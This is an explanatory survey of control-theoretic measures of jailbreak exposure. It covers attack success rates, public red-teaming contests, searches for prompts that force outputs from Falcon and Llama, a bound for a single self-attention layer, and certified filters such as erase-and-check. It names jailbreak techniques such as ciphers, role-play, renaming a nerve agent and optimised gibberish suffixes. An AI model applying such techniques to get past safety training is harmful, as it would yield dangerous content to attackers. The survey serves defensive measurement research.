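# Prompt controllability and reachable outputs as measures of jailbreak exposure

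## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and the language model as a control system

Prompt controllability is the extent to which someone can determine what a language model writes by choosing the text it receives. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an operator can steer a machine or process by adjusting its inputs. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) and *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. Both groups treated the prompt as the operator's input and asked which outputs the operator could produce by choosing the right prompt.

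In AI safety, the outputs that matter are those that nobody should be able to get from a model, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers train their models to refuse requests for them, and attackers look for prompts that get around the training. Testers usually report the danger as a success rate, the share of attempted attacks that worked. A control-theoretic measure would describe the whole range of outputs that prompts can produce, including those that no tester has found yet.

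### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues tested Llama models, which had vocabularies of about 30,000 tokens, and Falcon models, which had vocabularies of 65,536. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

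Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called the temperature, T, makes more even as it rises. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the odds between them are about 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2. As T approaches zero, the odds grow without limit and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

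The user's message is only part of the sequence that a chatbot's model receives. The company that runs the chatbot normally begins the sequence with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user cannot change and often cannot see. The sequence also includes earlier turns of the conversation.

### What an attack success rate counts

In safety training, the developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model produce output it was trained to refuse. Some successful jailbreaks are crude, such as very long prompts or erratic capitalisation. In a public test Anthropic ran in February 2025, the methods that worked included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a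 nerve agent with "water".

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave, either by hand or automatically. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a response judged harmful by a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model. Current rates for the best-defended models are low. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one attempt breaks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of the 24 models to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

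These are rates per attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published rates usually count goals met instead, where a goal is one forbidden request, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

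The effect is large on real models. An earlier study sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, sampled one reply to each, and scored 31% of them as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, counted a request as a success if any reply was harmful, and got 83%. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

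An attack success rate of zero is harder to interpret than a high one, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 1.5 × 10^48 prompts of exactly ten tokens. Gray Swan's tracker lists one body of red-teaming with 5.7 million attempts, a negligible fraction of that number. Attackers do not pick tokens blindly, and clever search helps enormously, but a search that finds no jailbreak may still have missed one.

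In a public test, Anthropic put a Claude model behind a set of filters and invited anyone to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions. Anthropic had not changed the filters during the test, so this jailbreak was already available on the first day, when the measured success rate for the full challenge was zero. An automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, which affects how soon someone finds a jailbreak but not whether it exists.

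The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found one that worked across every domain on xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI added that this result was "not a certificate of safety".

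Specialists with more time have tended to find jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months apart from it. Rising effort is real progress for defenders, but it measures how hard jailbreaks are to find and does not settle whether they exist.

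### A heated room and a chatbot

Control theory has terms for describing what a system can be made to do, as opposed to what somebody has made it do so far. In a heated room, for example, the state is the current temperature, the control input is the heater setting, and the output is the thermometer reading. If the heater can add at most 10°C in an hour and the room loses no heat, the reachable set for one hour is every temperature from 15°C to 25°C when the room starts at 15°C, and every temperature from 5°C to 15°C when it starts at 5°C.

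Controllability is a stricter condition, which a set of temperatures meets if the occupant can reach all of it from every starting temperature. By this measure the occupant has little control over the room, because 22°C is unreachable from the colder start and the heater can never cool the room.

The same terms fit a chatbot.

| Term | Heated room | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Present temperature | All the tokens so far |
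| Initial state | Temperature at the start | Imposed text, x₀: the part of the input the attacker cannot change, such as a system prompt |
| Control input | Heater setting | The text the attacker chooses, u, usually a string of k tokens |
| Output | Thermometer reading | The text the model generates, y, or some measurement of it |
| Reachable set | Temperatures attainable within the hour | R(x₀): all outputs that some allowed u can produce from x₀ |
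| Controllability | Every temperature in a range, from every start | Every output in a chosen set, from every imposed text or nearly every one |

Textbook control theory does not fit language models perfectly. For example, *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, Bhargava's plain-language companion essay to the 2023 paper, notes that a model's state gets longer with every token, whereas a room always has a single temperature. Each new token also comes from either the user or the model, while a heater and the laws of physics act on a room at the same time. The formal definitions exclude outputs that the user simply typed, since otherwise a user could "reach" any output that way.

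Researchers also define the time step and the output differently. Bhargava and colleagues use one token as the step and the generated tokens as the output. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use one turn of conversation as the step and a measurement of the reply as the output, such as its length or whether a classifier labels it toxic. The *GenCtrl* approach suits jailbreaks well because a judge's verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is also a measurement of the reply.

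In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), treats the model with its fixed parameters as the plant. A commercial chatbot also has filters around the model. When Anthropic tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a Claude model, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the same model behind its filters. A reachable set computed for the model alone therefore does not apply to the model with filters, or vice versa.

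### When a model is exposed

Write H for the harmful set, meaning every output that a stated judge labels harmful. A chatbot with imposed text x₀ is exposed to jailbreaks when

R(x₀) ∩ H ≠ ∅,

that is, when the reachable set and the harmful set share at least one element. Put a vaccine that spoils above 24°C in the heated room and the condition is the same. If the room starts at 15°C, a careless or malicious occupant can ruin the vaccine within the hour. If it starts at 5°C, no heater setting will do it. The starting state can decide the matter, which is one reason why companies put effort into system prompts.

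Exposure is a much weaker condition than controllability. A model is controllable only if every target output can be reached from every starting text, whereas an attacker needs just one harmful output from the starting text they face. The room that starts at 15°C is hardly controllable, yet the vaccine still spoils. Similarly, most attempts to set a chatbot's tone, length or subject might fail, while the right string of characters still makes it produce a synthesis route. Evidence that a model is hard to control therefore doesn't by itself show that it isn't exposed. However, a model that is controllable on a set that includes a harmful output is exposed under every imposed text.

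Showing that one harmful sentence is unreachable is of little use to a defender, because H also contains every paraphrase and translation of it, and every version with the steps in a different order. The intersection of H and the reachable set is empty only if all of these are unreachable too.

Sampling complicates the condition. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one output, so an output is either reachable or not. Under sampling, every text has some chance of following any prompt, because the exponential in the probability formula is never zero, unless the developer cuts off the least probable tokens before the draw. Without that cutoff, the reachable set contains everything, including H, so calling the model exposed is true but uninformative. Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning "albeit with small probability", and they define a stronger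 property, reachability with near certainty. In practice, one can either assume greedy decoding and ask which outputs are reachable, or keep the randomness and ask how much probability falls on H.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and probabilities

A prompt that works gives a lower bound on exposure, because it shows that at least this much harmful output can be reached. It is the easiest evidence to check, since anyone with access to the same system can run the prompt and read the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red-teaming in this role as a kind of "existence proof". They also warn that replies can be misjudged, citing a case in which automatic judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one. Computer searches for prompts also give lower bounds. When Bhargava and colleagues find a prompt that produces a given token, the token is reachable, but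 a failed search doesn't show that it is unreachable.

A proof that no prompt in a stated class, such as all prompts of at most k tokens, can elicit certain harmful outputs gives an upper bound on the harmful output that class can produce. The proof has to cover the whole class without testing each prompt. Defenders would most like to have this kind of proof, but few exist. Bhargava and colleagues prove a result of this form for a single self-attention layer, the component through which the tokens in a sequence influence one another. A working model stacks many such layers with other components in between, so the theorem does not establish such a bound for a chatbot.

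Some results give a probability of reaching an output, under stated assumptions. Cheng and colleagues calculate how many random trials are enough for the sample to contain, with a chosen confidence, every type of output whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so it can be used on commercial systems. But it does not cover outputs rarer than the threshold, and it holds only for prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, so it does not apply to an attacker who searches for rare prompts. An attack success rate used as a forecast is limited in a similar way, because it estimates a probability for the mix of attacks and the number of tries that the testers used.

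### Text-only and internal access

All of these results depend on which control inputs the attacker can use. A person who reaches a closed model through a website or a programming interface can only write text. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters the developer has published, can also leave out the filters, add a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs (activation steering), or alter the parameters themselves. In the comparison by Nosrati and colleagues, prompts and steering change the model's behaviour only temporarily, whereas edits to the parameters are permanent.

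Testers have begun to account for the difference between closed and open-weight models. For the safety index described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would do the same. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

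More access can only enlarge the reachable set, since an attacker who can steer activations can also use text prompts. A text prompt that jailbreaks an open-weight model therefore works both for attackers limited to prompts and for those who can steer activations. However, a proof that no text prompt works does not rule out attacks that edit activations, and a successful steering attack does not establish that any prompt could have produced the same output.

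## Finding out what short prompts can make a model say

### Steering a conversation between meanings

In early 2023, the operator of a popular chatbot limited public access after users steered it into saying things that ordinary readers found eerie or offensive. Soatto and colleagues opened their May 2023 paper with this episode and asked whether a user could bring a bot to any state by choosing the right prompts. They concluded that a skilled adversary could if the model meets certain conditions, but they had no way to test those conditions on a real model.

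With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10^4000 possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. To make the problem smaller, the theory covers only "meaningful sentences", which are texts that someone could have posted on the internet. Formally, these are any texts one can build by cutting up, completing and recombining the text already there. They don't have to be true or even sensible.

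In this theory, a meaning is a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 degrees Celsius" would normally belong to the same set, and two sentences can share a meaning without sharing a word. The classifier learns equivalence from human judgements, so a category is poorly defined if half the annotators call a sentence toxic and half call it harmless. This definition fits jailbreaks well because a harmful set is also a class of texts that a judge groups together.

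In a conversation between a user and a bot, the user's turns are the control input. Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence with near certainty in a finite number of steps. They prove that controlling the last few tokens of a conversation requires the model's next-token function to be surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They also prove that a stricter condition guarantees this control.

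Soatto and colleagues assume that well-trained chatbots meet these conditions. They call this assumption "the most fragile element of our analysis", because testing it would take experiments on a scale that nobody could run. Their own experiments checked whether language models can judge the meaning of complete sentences, and none tried to steer a chatbot. For jailbreaks, the paper argues that an adversary can reach toxic meanings if the assumption holds. It doesn't give an example of a harmful output that some prompt reaches, or prove that any harmful output is unreachable.

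Soatto and colleagues also use their framework to compare a bot trained on both toxic and harmless text with one trained only on harmless text. They conclude that an attacker trying to reach a toxic meaning in as few turns as possible would need no more turns with the second bot, and perhaps fewer, because it is worse at recognising toxic text, which leaves the attacker more inputs to work with. A bot that recognises toxic text early could steer away before it completes a toxic reply. But such corrections change the replies that harmless users get, and the researchers don't expect anyone to find the best trade-off for present-day models without simplifying assumptions.

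### Dropping the restriction to meaningful text

In October 2023, Bhargava and colleagues took up the question and let both prompts and outputs be any string of tokens. They objected to the earlier theory, by Soatto and colleagues, on practical grounds. Soatto and colleagues concede that their theory cannot predict the reachable set when a bot is fed gibberish, because the bot is then outside the conditions it was trained for. But users can type gibberish, and computer searches for effective prompts often return strings that no person would write. A theory of jailbreaks that excluded nonsense prompts would therefore miss some of the best-known attacks.

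A drawback of the change is that outputs are now exact strings, so two paraphrases of the same recipe count as different outputs. Finding a prompt that produces one doesn't show whether any prompt can produce the other.

In their formal system, the state x(t) is the sequence of tokens at step t, and the control input u(t) is either one token or nothing. The transition map, the rule that turns one state into the next, is

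x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) if the user supplies a token,

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′ if the user supplies nothing,

where "+" means appending and x′ is a token from the model. Their experiments use greedy decoding. The readout map turns a state into an output by returning its last r tokens.

An output y of r tokens is reachable from imposed text x₀ if some control input, or prompt, makes the model generate y as its very next r tokens. If the model writes a disclaimer before a recipe, the prompt has reached the combined string but not the recipe alone. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every reachable output, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those that prompts of at most k tokens can produce. Raising k can add outputs to Rᵏ(x₀) but never remove any.

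Nobody can test full controllability, which would cover every possible output and every imposed text, so Bhargava and colleagues defined a statistical version. Take a dataset D of pairs, each consisting of an imposed text x₀ and a target output y. The model is k-ε controllable on D if

Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε

for a pair drawn from D. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, at most 3% of the pairs have a target that no prompt of ten tokens or fewer can produce.

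### A model with three tokens

A toy model small enough to check completely shows how these quantities behave. It has a vocabulary of A, B and C and greedily decodes a single output token. The user's prompt goes before the imposed text, as in the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues. For example, if the prompt is CB and the imposed text is A, the model's input is CBA. There is one prompt of length 0, three of length 1 and nine of length 2.

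| Prompt | Output when the imposed text is A | Output when the imposed text is B |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | A | B |
| A | A | B |
| B | B | B |
| C | A | A |
| AA | A | B |
| AB | A | A |
| AC | B | B |
| BA | B | B |
| BB | A | B |
| BC | A | A |
| CA | B | B |
| CB | C | A |
| CC | A | B |

When the imposed text is A, the reachable set is {A} with no prompt, {A, B} with prompts of up to one token and {A, B, C} with up to two. When the imposed text is B, the set grows from {B} to {A, B} and then stops growing.

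Suppose the dataset contains all six pairs of an imposed text and a target. With no prompt, four of the six targets are unreachable, so the smallest ε that satisfies the definition is 4/6. It falls to 2/6 at k = 1 and to 1/6 at k = 2.

Now suppose that C is harmful. Under imposed text A, the model is safe against one-token prompts but exposed to two-token prompts, although only one prompt in thirteen makes it output C. Under imposed text B, it is safe against both. The figure of 1/6 doesn't show this because it averages over harmless and harmful targets. The relevance of ε to jailbreaks therefore depends on the targets in the dataset. If the dataset contained only the two pairs whose target is C, ε would be 1 at k = 1 and 1/2 at k = 2.

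The table also shows how a search can fail. A program might look for a prompt that produces C under imposed text A by first finding the one-token prompt that makes C most probable, then trying only prompts that add a token in front of it. If that first token is A, the program tests AA, BA and CA, finds nothing, and reports failure. It never tries CB, which does produce C. The measured ε at k = 2 is then 2/6, twice the true value.

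### The experiment on Falcon and Llama

Real models have too many possible prompts to check them all, so Bhargava and colleagues used a search program. For each pair in the dataset, the program tried one-token prompts first and moved on to longer ones, up to ten tokens, only if the shorter ones failed. A prompt succeeded only if it made the target the model's most probable next token. The program built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time. For longer prompts, it started with random tokens and repeatedly replaced them with others that made the target more probable, using a method that other researchers had developed to find jailbreaks. One such run took about two minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the smaller models.

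They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. The imposed texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and every target was a single token. In the main test, the imposed texts were 8 to 32 tokens long and the target was the token that came next in the article. Another test used the 75 most likely next tokens according to the model, and the hardest test used tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. The table gives the share of targets reached with prompts of at most ten tokens.

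| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.16% of 5,000 pairs | 98.64% of 5,000 pairs | 97.00% of 500 pairs |
| One of the 75 likeliest | 89.39% of 1,875 pairs | 85.49% of 1,875 pairs | 85.71% of 750 pairs |
| Drawn uniformly | 46.43% of 616 pairs | Not tested | Not tested |

In the notation above, Falcon-7b is k-ε controllable on the true next tokens with k = 10 and ε = 0.0284.

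The figures don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the 97.00% for Falcon-40b is about 1.5 percentage points, well above the difference between it and Falcon-7b. The figures also don't support ranking Llama against Falcon, because the two families divide text into tokens differently. The results for the 75 most likely tokens are less certain than the number of pairs suggests, since the 1,875 pairs came from only 25 imposed texts and the 750 pairs from only ten.

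Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search reached, a token's initial rank in the model's vocabulary hardly predicted how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely token. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer.

Likelihood still mattered when comparing datasets. Falcon-7b's success rate fell from 89% to 46% when the targets changed from likely tokens to random ones. A uniform draw of 616 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 will contain, on average, less than one of the 75 likeliest, so nearly all the tokens in the random test had low probability under the model. In the tests with likelier targets, Bhargava and colleagues also found that tokens to which the model already gave a high enough probability never needed the longest prompts, though below that level probability was a poor guide to the prompt length needed.

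The experiment shows that a few well-chosen tokens can make a very improbable token the most probable one. An attacker may therefore be able to elicit a harmful continuation even if it is very improbable under ordinary prompts, so safety testers cannot conclude from that low probability that a model is safe.

### What a failed search leaves open

These figures are only lower bounds on the share of reachable targets, because a failed search does not show that a token is out of reach. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also say that over half of the uniformly drawn targets "were unreachable", when the evidence shows only that the search did not reach them.

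The measured share of failures, ε̂, is an upper bound on ε, the true share of unreachable targets in the same dataset, but the gap between them is unknown. For the random targets, ε̂ is 0.54, so ε could be anywhere from 0 to 0.54. A defender who treated 0.54 as a measure of safety would be relying on attackers not having a better search method than the one used in the measurement.

The ten-token limit is also a problem because an attacker typing into a chatbot can usually enter far more than ten tokens. When the target was the true next token, the share of failures fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional prompt token. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this pattern continues beyond ten. If it does, longer prompts would reach nearly everything in the dataset.

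Suppose someone ran the same procedure on a dataset of harmful requests, and counted a request as reached when the search found any prompt whose reply a judge labelled harmful. The measured share of successes, 1 − ε̂, would then be the per-goal attack success rate for an attacker limited to k tokens. Measuring k-ε controllability by search is therefore a form of red-teaming. It fixes the prompt length, the decoding method and the list of targets in advance, which makes results easier to compare. But like any other red-teaming result, it gives only a lower bound on the risk, because the search can miss prompts that work.

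The experiment also differs from a jailbreak. The versions of Falcon and Llama tested had been trained to continue text but had not had safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome. The imposed text was a short excerpt from an encyclopaedia article and contained no instructions to resist anything. It came between the user's prompt and the output, whereas a chatbot's system prompt comes before the user's message. Bhargava and colleagues say that both orders are reasonable, but they tested only this one.

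The largest gap is output length, since a single token can't contain a synthesis route. A prompt that makes a model begin its reply with "Sure" might still get a refusal in the next sentence. The paper leaves outputs of several tokens to future work, along with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many leading models now do.

### Longer outputs and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the k-ε experiment on a newer or safety-trained model by the end of 2026. Researchers who take the control-theoretic view have moved to estimating reachable sets from random samples. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a review of the field from November 2026, uses the formality of a model's replies, not their harmfulness, as its worked example of a reachable set. However, work on jailbreaks and memorisation has tested some of what the original experiment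 left out.

Exact strings get harder to force as they get longer. This is expected because under greedy decoding each prompt gives one output, so prompts of at most ten tokens can reach only a tiny fraction of all twenty-token strings. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), a prompt of 256 tokens made a model produce one particular 15-digit number, and the results suggest that prompts must grow faster than the strings they force. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) suggests that length matters because a gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model responds increasingly to its own text. It also argues that models are easier to guide towards text to which they already assign a high probability.

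A 15-digit number is about as unnatural as text can be, and an attacker rarely needs one exact string. Any wording of a recipe will do, including the one the model is most likely to produce. The difficulty of forcing exact strings therefore probably overstates how hard it is to reach a harmful meaning. The most useful measure for jailbreaks would combine the two 2023 approaches by allowing any string as a prompt, as Bhargava and colleagues do, and treating outputs as meanings, as Soatto and colleagues do.

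Exact strings also have a loophole, because a prompt can contain the target and ask the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, while studying how much training text models memorise. A model that is good at repeating will output almost anything on request, so the existence of a prompt that produces a string proves little about whether the model has stored it. They therefore looked for the shortest prompt that produces a given string and counted the string as memorised only if that prompt had fewer tokens than the string. The k-ε experiment had no such safeguard, since a ten-token prompt can easily contain a one-token target.

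The same concern applies to harmful text. An attacker who must supply a recipe to make the model repeat it gains nothing, even though the recipe is by definition in the reachable set.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also give an example in which the imposed text comes before the control input, as it does in chatbots. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of Llama trained for conversation, a system prompt that told it not to provide famous quotations. When asked for one, the model apologised and declined. The researchers then searched for and found a few extra tokens that, when added to the user's request, made the model produce a complete quotation. One harmless quotation is weak evidence, but in this case a short control input overcame an explicit prohibition.

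In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a k-ε experiment on harmful outputs. They trained one language model to write prompts that make another produce a chosen text. Their targets included 574 harmful strings, such as a threat to hack someone's account and leak their personal information, and they counted a success only when the other model's greedy output matched the string exactly. On Llama-3.1 8B, a newer model with safety training, they succeeded for 98.8% of the strings with prompts of at most 128 tokens. They call this an attack success rate, but it can also be read as a measured ε of about 0.012 at k = 128.

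The result is a strong lower bound, and it covers whole sentences instead of single tokens. It is less clear what it means for real harm, because some of the prompts simply ask the model to repeat the target, which is possible within 128 tokens. A second test by Li and colleagues is closer to what an attacker wants, since the attacker did not need to know the answer in advance. It used 50 harmful requests, such as one for a bomb-making tutorial, and an automatic grader judged whether each reply complied.

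This second test also shows how much the measured ε depends on the search. An early version of the prompt-writing model, trained only on examples of prompts and replies, succeeded on 42% of the requests. After further training that rewarded effective prompts, it succeeded on 98%. The measured ε therefore fell from 0.58 to 0.02, although Llama-3.1 8B had not changed. The grader sometimes mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, as Li and colleagues note, but such errors would have to be very common to account for the difference.

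Li and colleagues then tried prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B on other models. The prompts produced 75.8% of the harmful strings on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but only about 10% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.9% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 50 requests, the best rates were 28% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude. The prompt-writing model was not trained against either of them, so the low figures partly reflect how poorly prompts transfer between models. They are lower bounds on what a search aimed directly at GPT-4o or Claude could have reached, and some of the remaining outputs may also have been reachable.

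## Proving that no short prompt can reach an output

Failing to find a prompt that produces an output doesn't show that none exists, so an upper bound on exposure needs a proof. Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single self-attention layer by working out how far a short prompt can move the layer's output. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it, designed so that they can prove which prompts it will block.

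### How a self-attention layer combines tokens

A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A self-attention layer updates each vector using information from the others. It first multiplies every vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key and divides each result by √D, where D is the number of entries in a key, to get a score. It then gives each token's value a weight of exp(score) and outputs the weighted average of all the values.

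Suppose the sequence contains m imposed tokens and k control tokens, and consider the output at one of the imposed tokens. Let g be the total weight of the imposed tokens in the average and s the total weight of the control tokens. Let a be the weighted average of the imposed values alone, and b the weighted average of the control values alone. The output is then

y = (g·a + s·b) / (g + s).

The attacker cannot change g or a, because they depend only on the imposed text. Without a prompt, the output is a. The attacker can change the output only through s and b, and the proof bounds both.

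### The self-attention control theorem

The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Write σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ for the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. Suppose that no imposed vector is longer than Mₓ and no control vector is longer than Mᵤ. An imposed token's query is then at most σ₁Mₓ long, and a control token's key is at most σ₂Mᵤ long. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so the score between them is at most

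α = σ₁σ₂MₓMᵤ / √D.

The k control tokens therefore have a total weight s of at most k·exp(α), and their average value b is at most σ₃Mᵤ long.

Now choose a target vector y*. If the layer outputs y*, nothing in the output can point at right angles to y*, so the perpendicular parts of g·a and s·b must cancel. The prompt can cancel a length of at most k·exp(α)·σ₃Mᵤ. If the perpendicular part of g·a is longer than that, no prompt of k tokens or fewer can produce y*. Dividing by g, and writing |a⊥| for the length of the part of a perpendicular to y*, gives the condition in the theorem:

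|a⊥| > kγ, where γ = exp(α)·σ₃Mᵤ / g.

The full target specifies an output for every imposed token, so it is unreachable if the condition holds for even one token. The proof holds for any control vectors up to the length limit, including vectors that match no real token, so it also covers every text prompt within that limit.

The threshold kγ rises in proportion to prompt length, so the theorem excludes fewer targets as prompts get longer. The threshold falls as g rises, which implies that a larger g excludes more targets. Bhargava and colleagues write the opposite, that a larger g may make targets easier to reach, but this doesn't follow from their inequality.

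### A worked example

Let all three largest singular values be 1, let no vector be longer than 2, and let keys have four entries. There are ten imposed tokens, whose scores with one another are all zero. Then α = (1 × 1 × 2 × 2)/√4 = 2, and exp(2) is about 7.39. Each imposed token has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so g = 10 and

γ = 7.39 × 1 × 2 / 10 ≈ 1.48.

The vector a is an average of value vectors whose lengths are at most 2, so its length is also at most 2. For a one-token prompt, the threshold is 1.48, and the theorem can exclude some targets. For a two-token prompt, the threshold is 2.96, and the theorem excludes nothing because no part of the vector can be that long.

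Suppose a is 2 units long and points north. The ten imposed tokens together contribute 20 units of northward pull, and one control token can contribute at most 14.8 units southward. Some northward pull always remains, so the output can never point due east. With one control token, the theorem excludes every target between about 48° and 132° from north. Two control tokens can contribute up to 29.6 units southward, enough to cancel the northward pull.

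The theorem does not exclude every unreachable target. One control token cannot turn the output due south, since 14.8 is less than 20, but the theorem's condition fails because a has no component perpendicular to that direction. The condition also fails for a target 100 units long that points north, even though an average of vectors no longer than 2 units cannot be 100 units long.

### Why the prompt must be shorter than the imposed text

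The cut-off between one and two tokens is an example of a general limit. Suppose the same maximum length, M, applies to imposed and control vectors. Scores among the imposed tokens are then also at most α, so g is at most m·exp(α), and kγ is at least (k/m)·σ₃M. But the length of a is at most σ₃M, so the theorem can exclude a target only if k/m is less than 1, meaning the prompt must be shorter than the imposed text. The theorem therefore can't exclude any target for an attacker who can write as much text as the system prompt contains.

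The prompt must usually be much shorter still, because k can come close to m only if the imposed tokens have nearly the highest possible scores with one another. In the example, where those scores were zero, ten imposed tokens protected against only one control token. If vectors could be 4 long instead of 2, α would be 8 and exp(α) about 2,981. With scores of zero, the imposed text would then need more than 2,981 tokens before the theorem could rule out even a one-token prompt. Bhargava and colleagues add that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, since most vectors then stretch far less than the proof allows for.

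### From one layer to a chatbot

The theorem proves an upper bound on what short prompts can do to one self-attention layer. The argument does not carry over to later layers of a full model, because after the first layer the vectors at the imposed positions already depend on the prompt, so g and a are no longer fixed. The proof also leaves out the feed-forward parts, which transform each token's vector separately, and the residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Bhargava and colleagues describe the extension to several layers as an open problem, and they report no value of γ for the Falcon and Llama models used in their prompt searches.

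The target is also an exact vector, whereas many different vectors can lead a model to the same next token. In the example, a one-token prompt always leaves a northward component of at least 0.30, and this margin means the theorem could be extended to a small region around an excluded target. But the theorem doesn't show how to translate a harmful set, which consists of finished texts, into a region of vectors inside one layer.

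Finally, the theorem limits outputs only at imposed positions. A chatbot generates the first token of its reply from the vector at the last position in the sequence. If the attacker's message comes last, the attacker controls that position, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem does apply if the chat software adds a fixed marker after the message, as many programs do.

### Filters that known attacks cannot beat

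A filter in front of the model is easier to analyse, because it only has to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. But a filter that stops every known attack may fail once attackers adapt to it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that rejects improbable text, such as the gibberish that automated attacks often add to a request. With a Llama 3 model behind the filter, the system refused all 50 harmful requests when they optimised the gibberish against the model alone, but almost none when they optimised it against the model and filter together.

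Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a method called erase-and-check whose guarantee does not depend on the attack. It needs a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text harmful or harmless, and a number d, the maximum number of tokens to erase. In its simplest form, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

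In an example from the paper, an attacker asks for instructions for a homemade explosive and adds six nonsense words, each counted as one token. With d = 10, the method checks eleven versions of the prompt. The version with six tokens erased is the request without the nonsense words. If the filter classifies that version as harmful, the method blocks the attack.

The same reasoning proves the guarantee. Let P be a request that the filter labels harmful, and suppose the attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the erased versions is exactly P, so the method must block the prompt. This holds regardless of what the added text says, how the attacker found it or how the filter works. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10^89 endings of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover them all.

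### Certified rates

The guarantee lets researchers measure protection against all these attacks without running any, by counting how many plain harmful requests the filter catches. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as a classifier, caught 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on 400 of the requests, caught all of the other 120.

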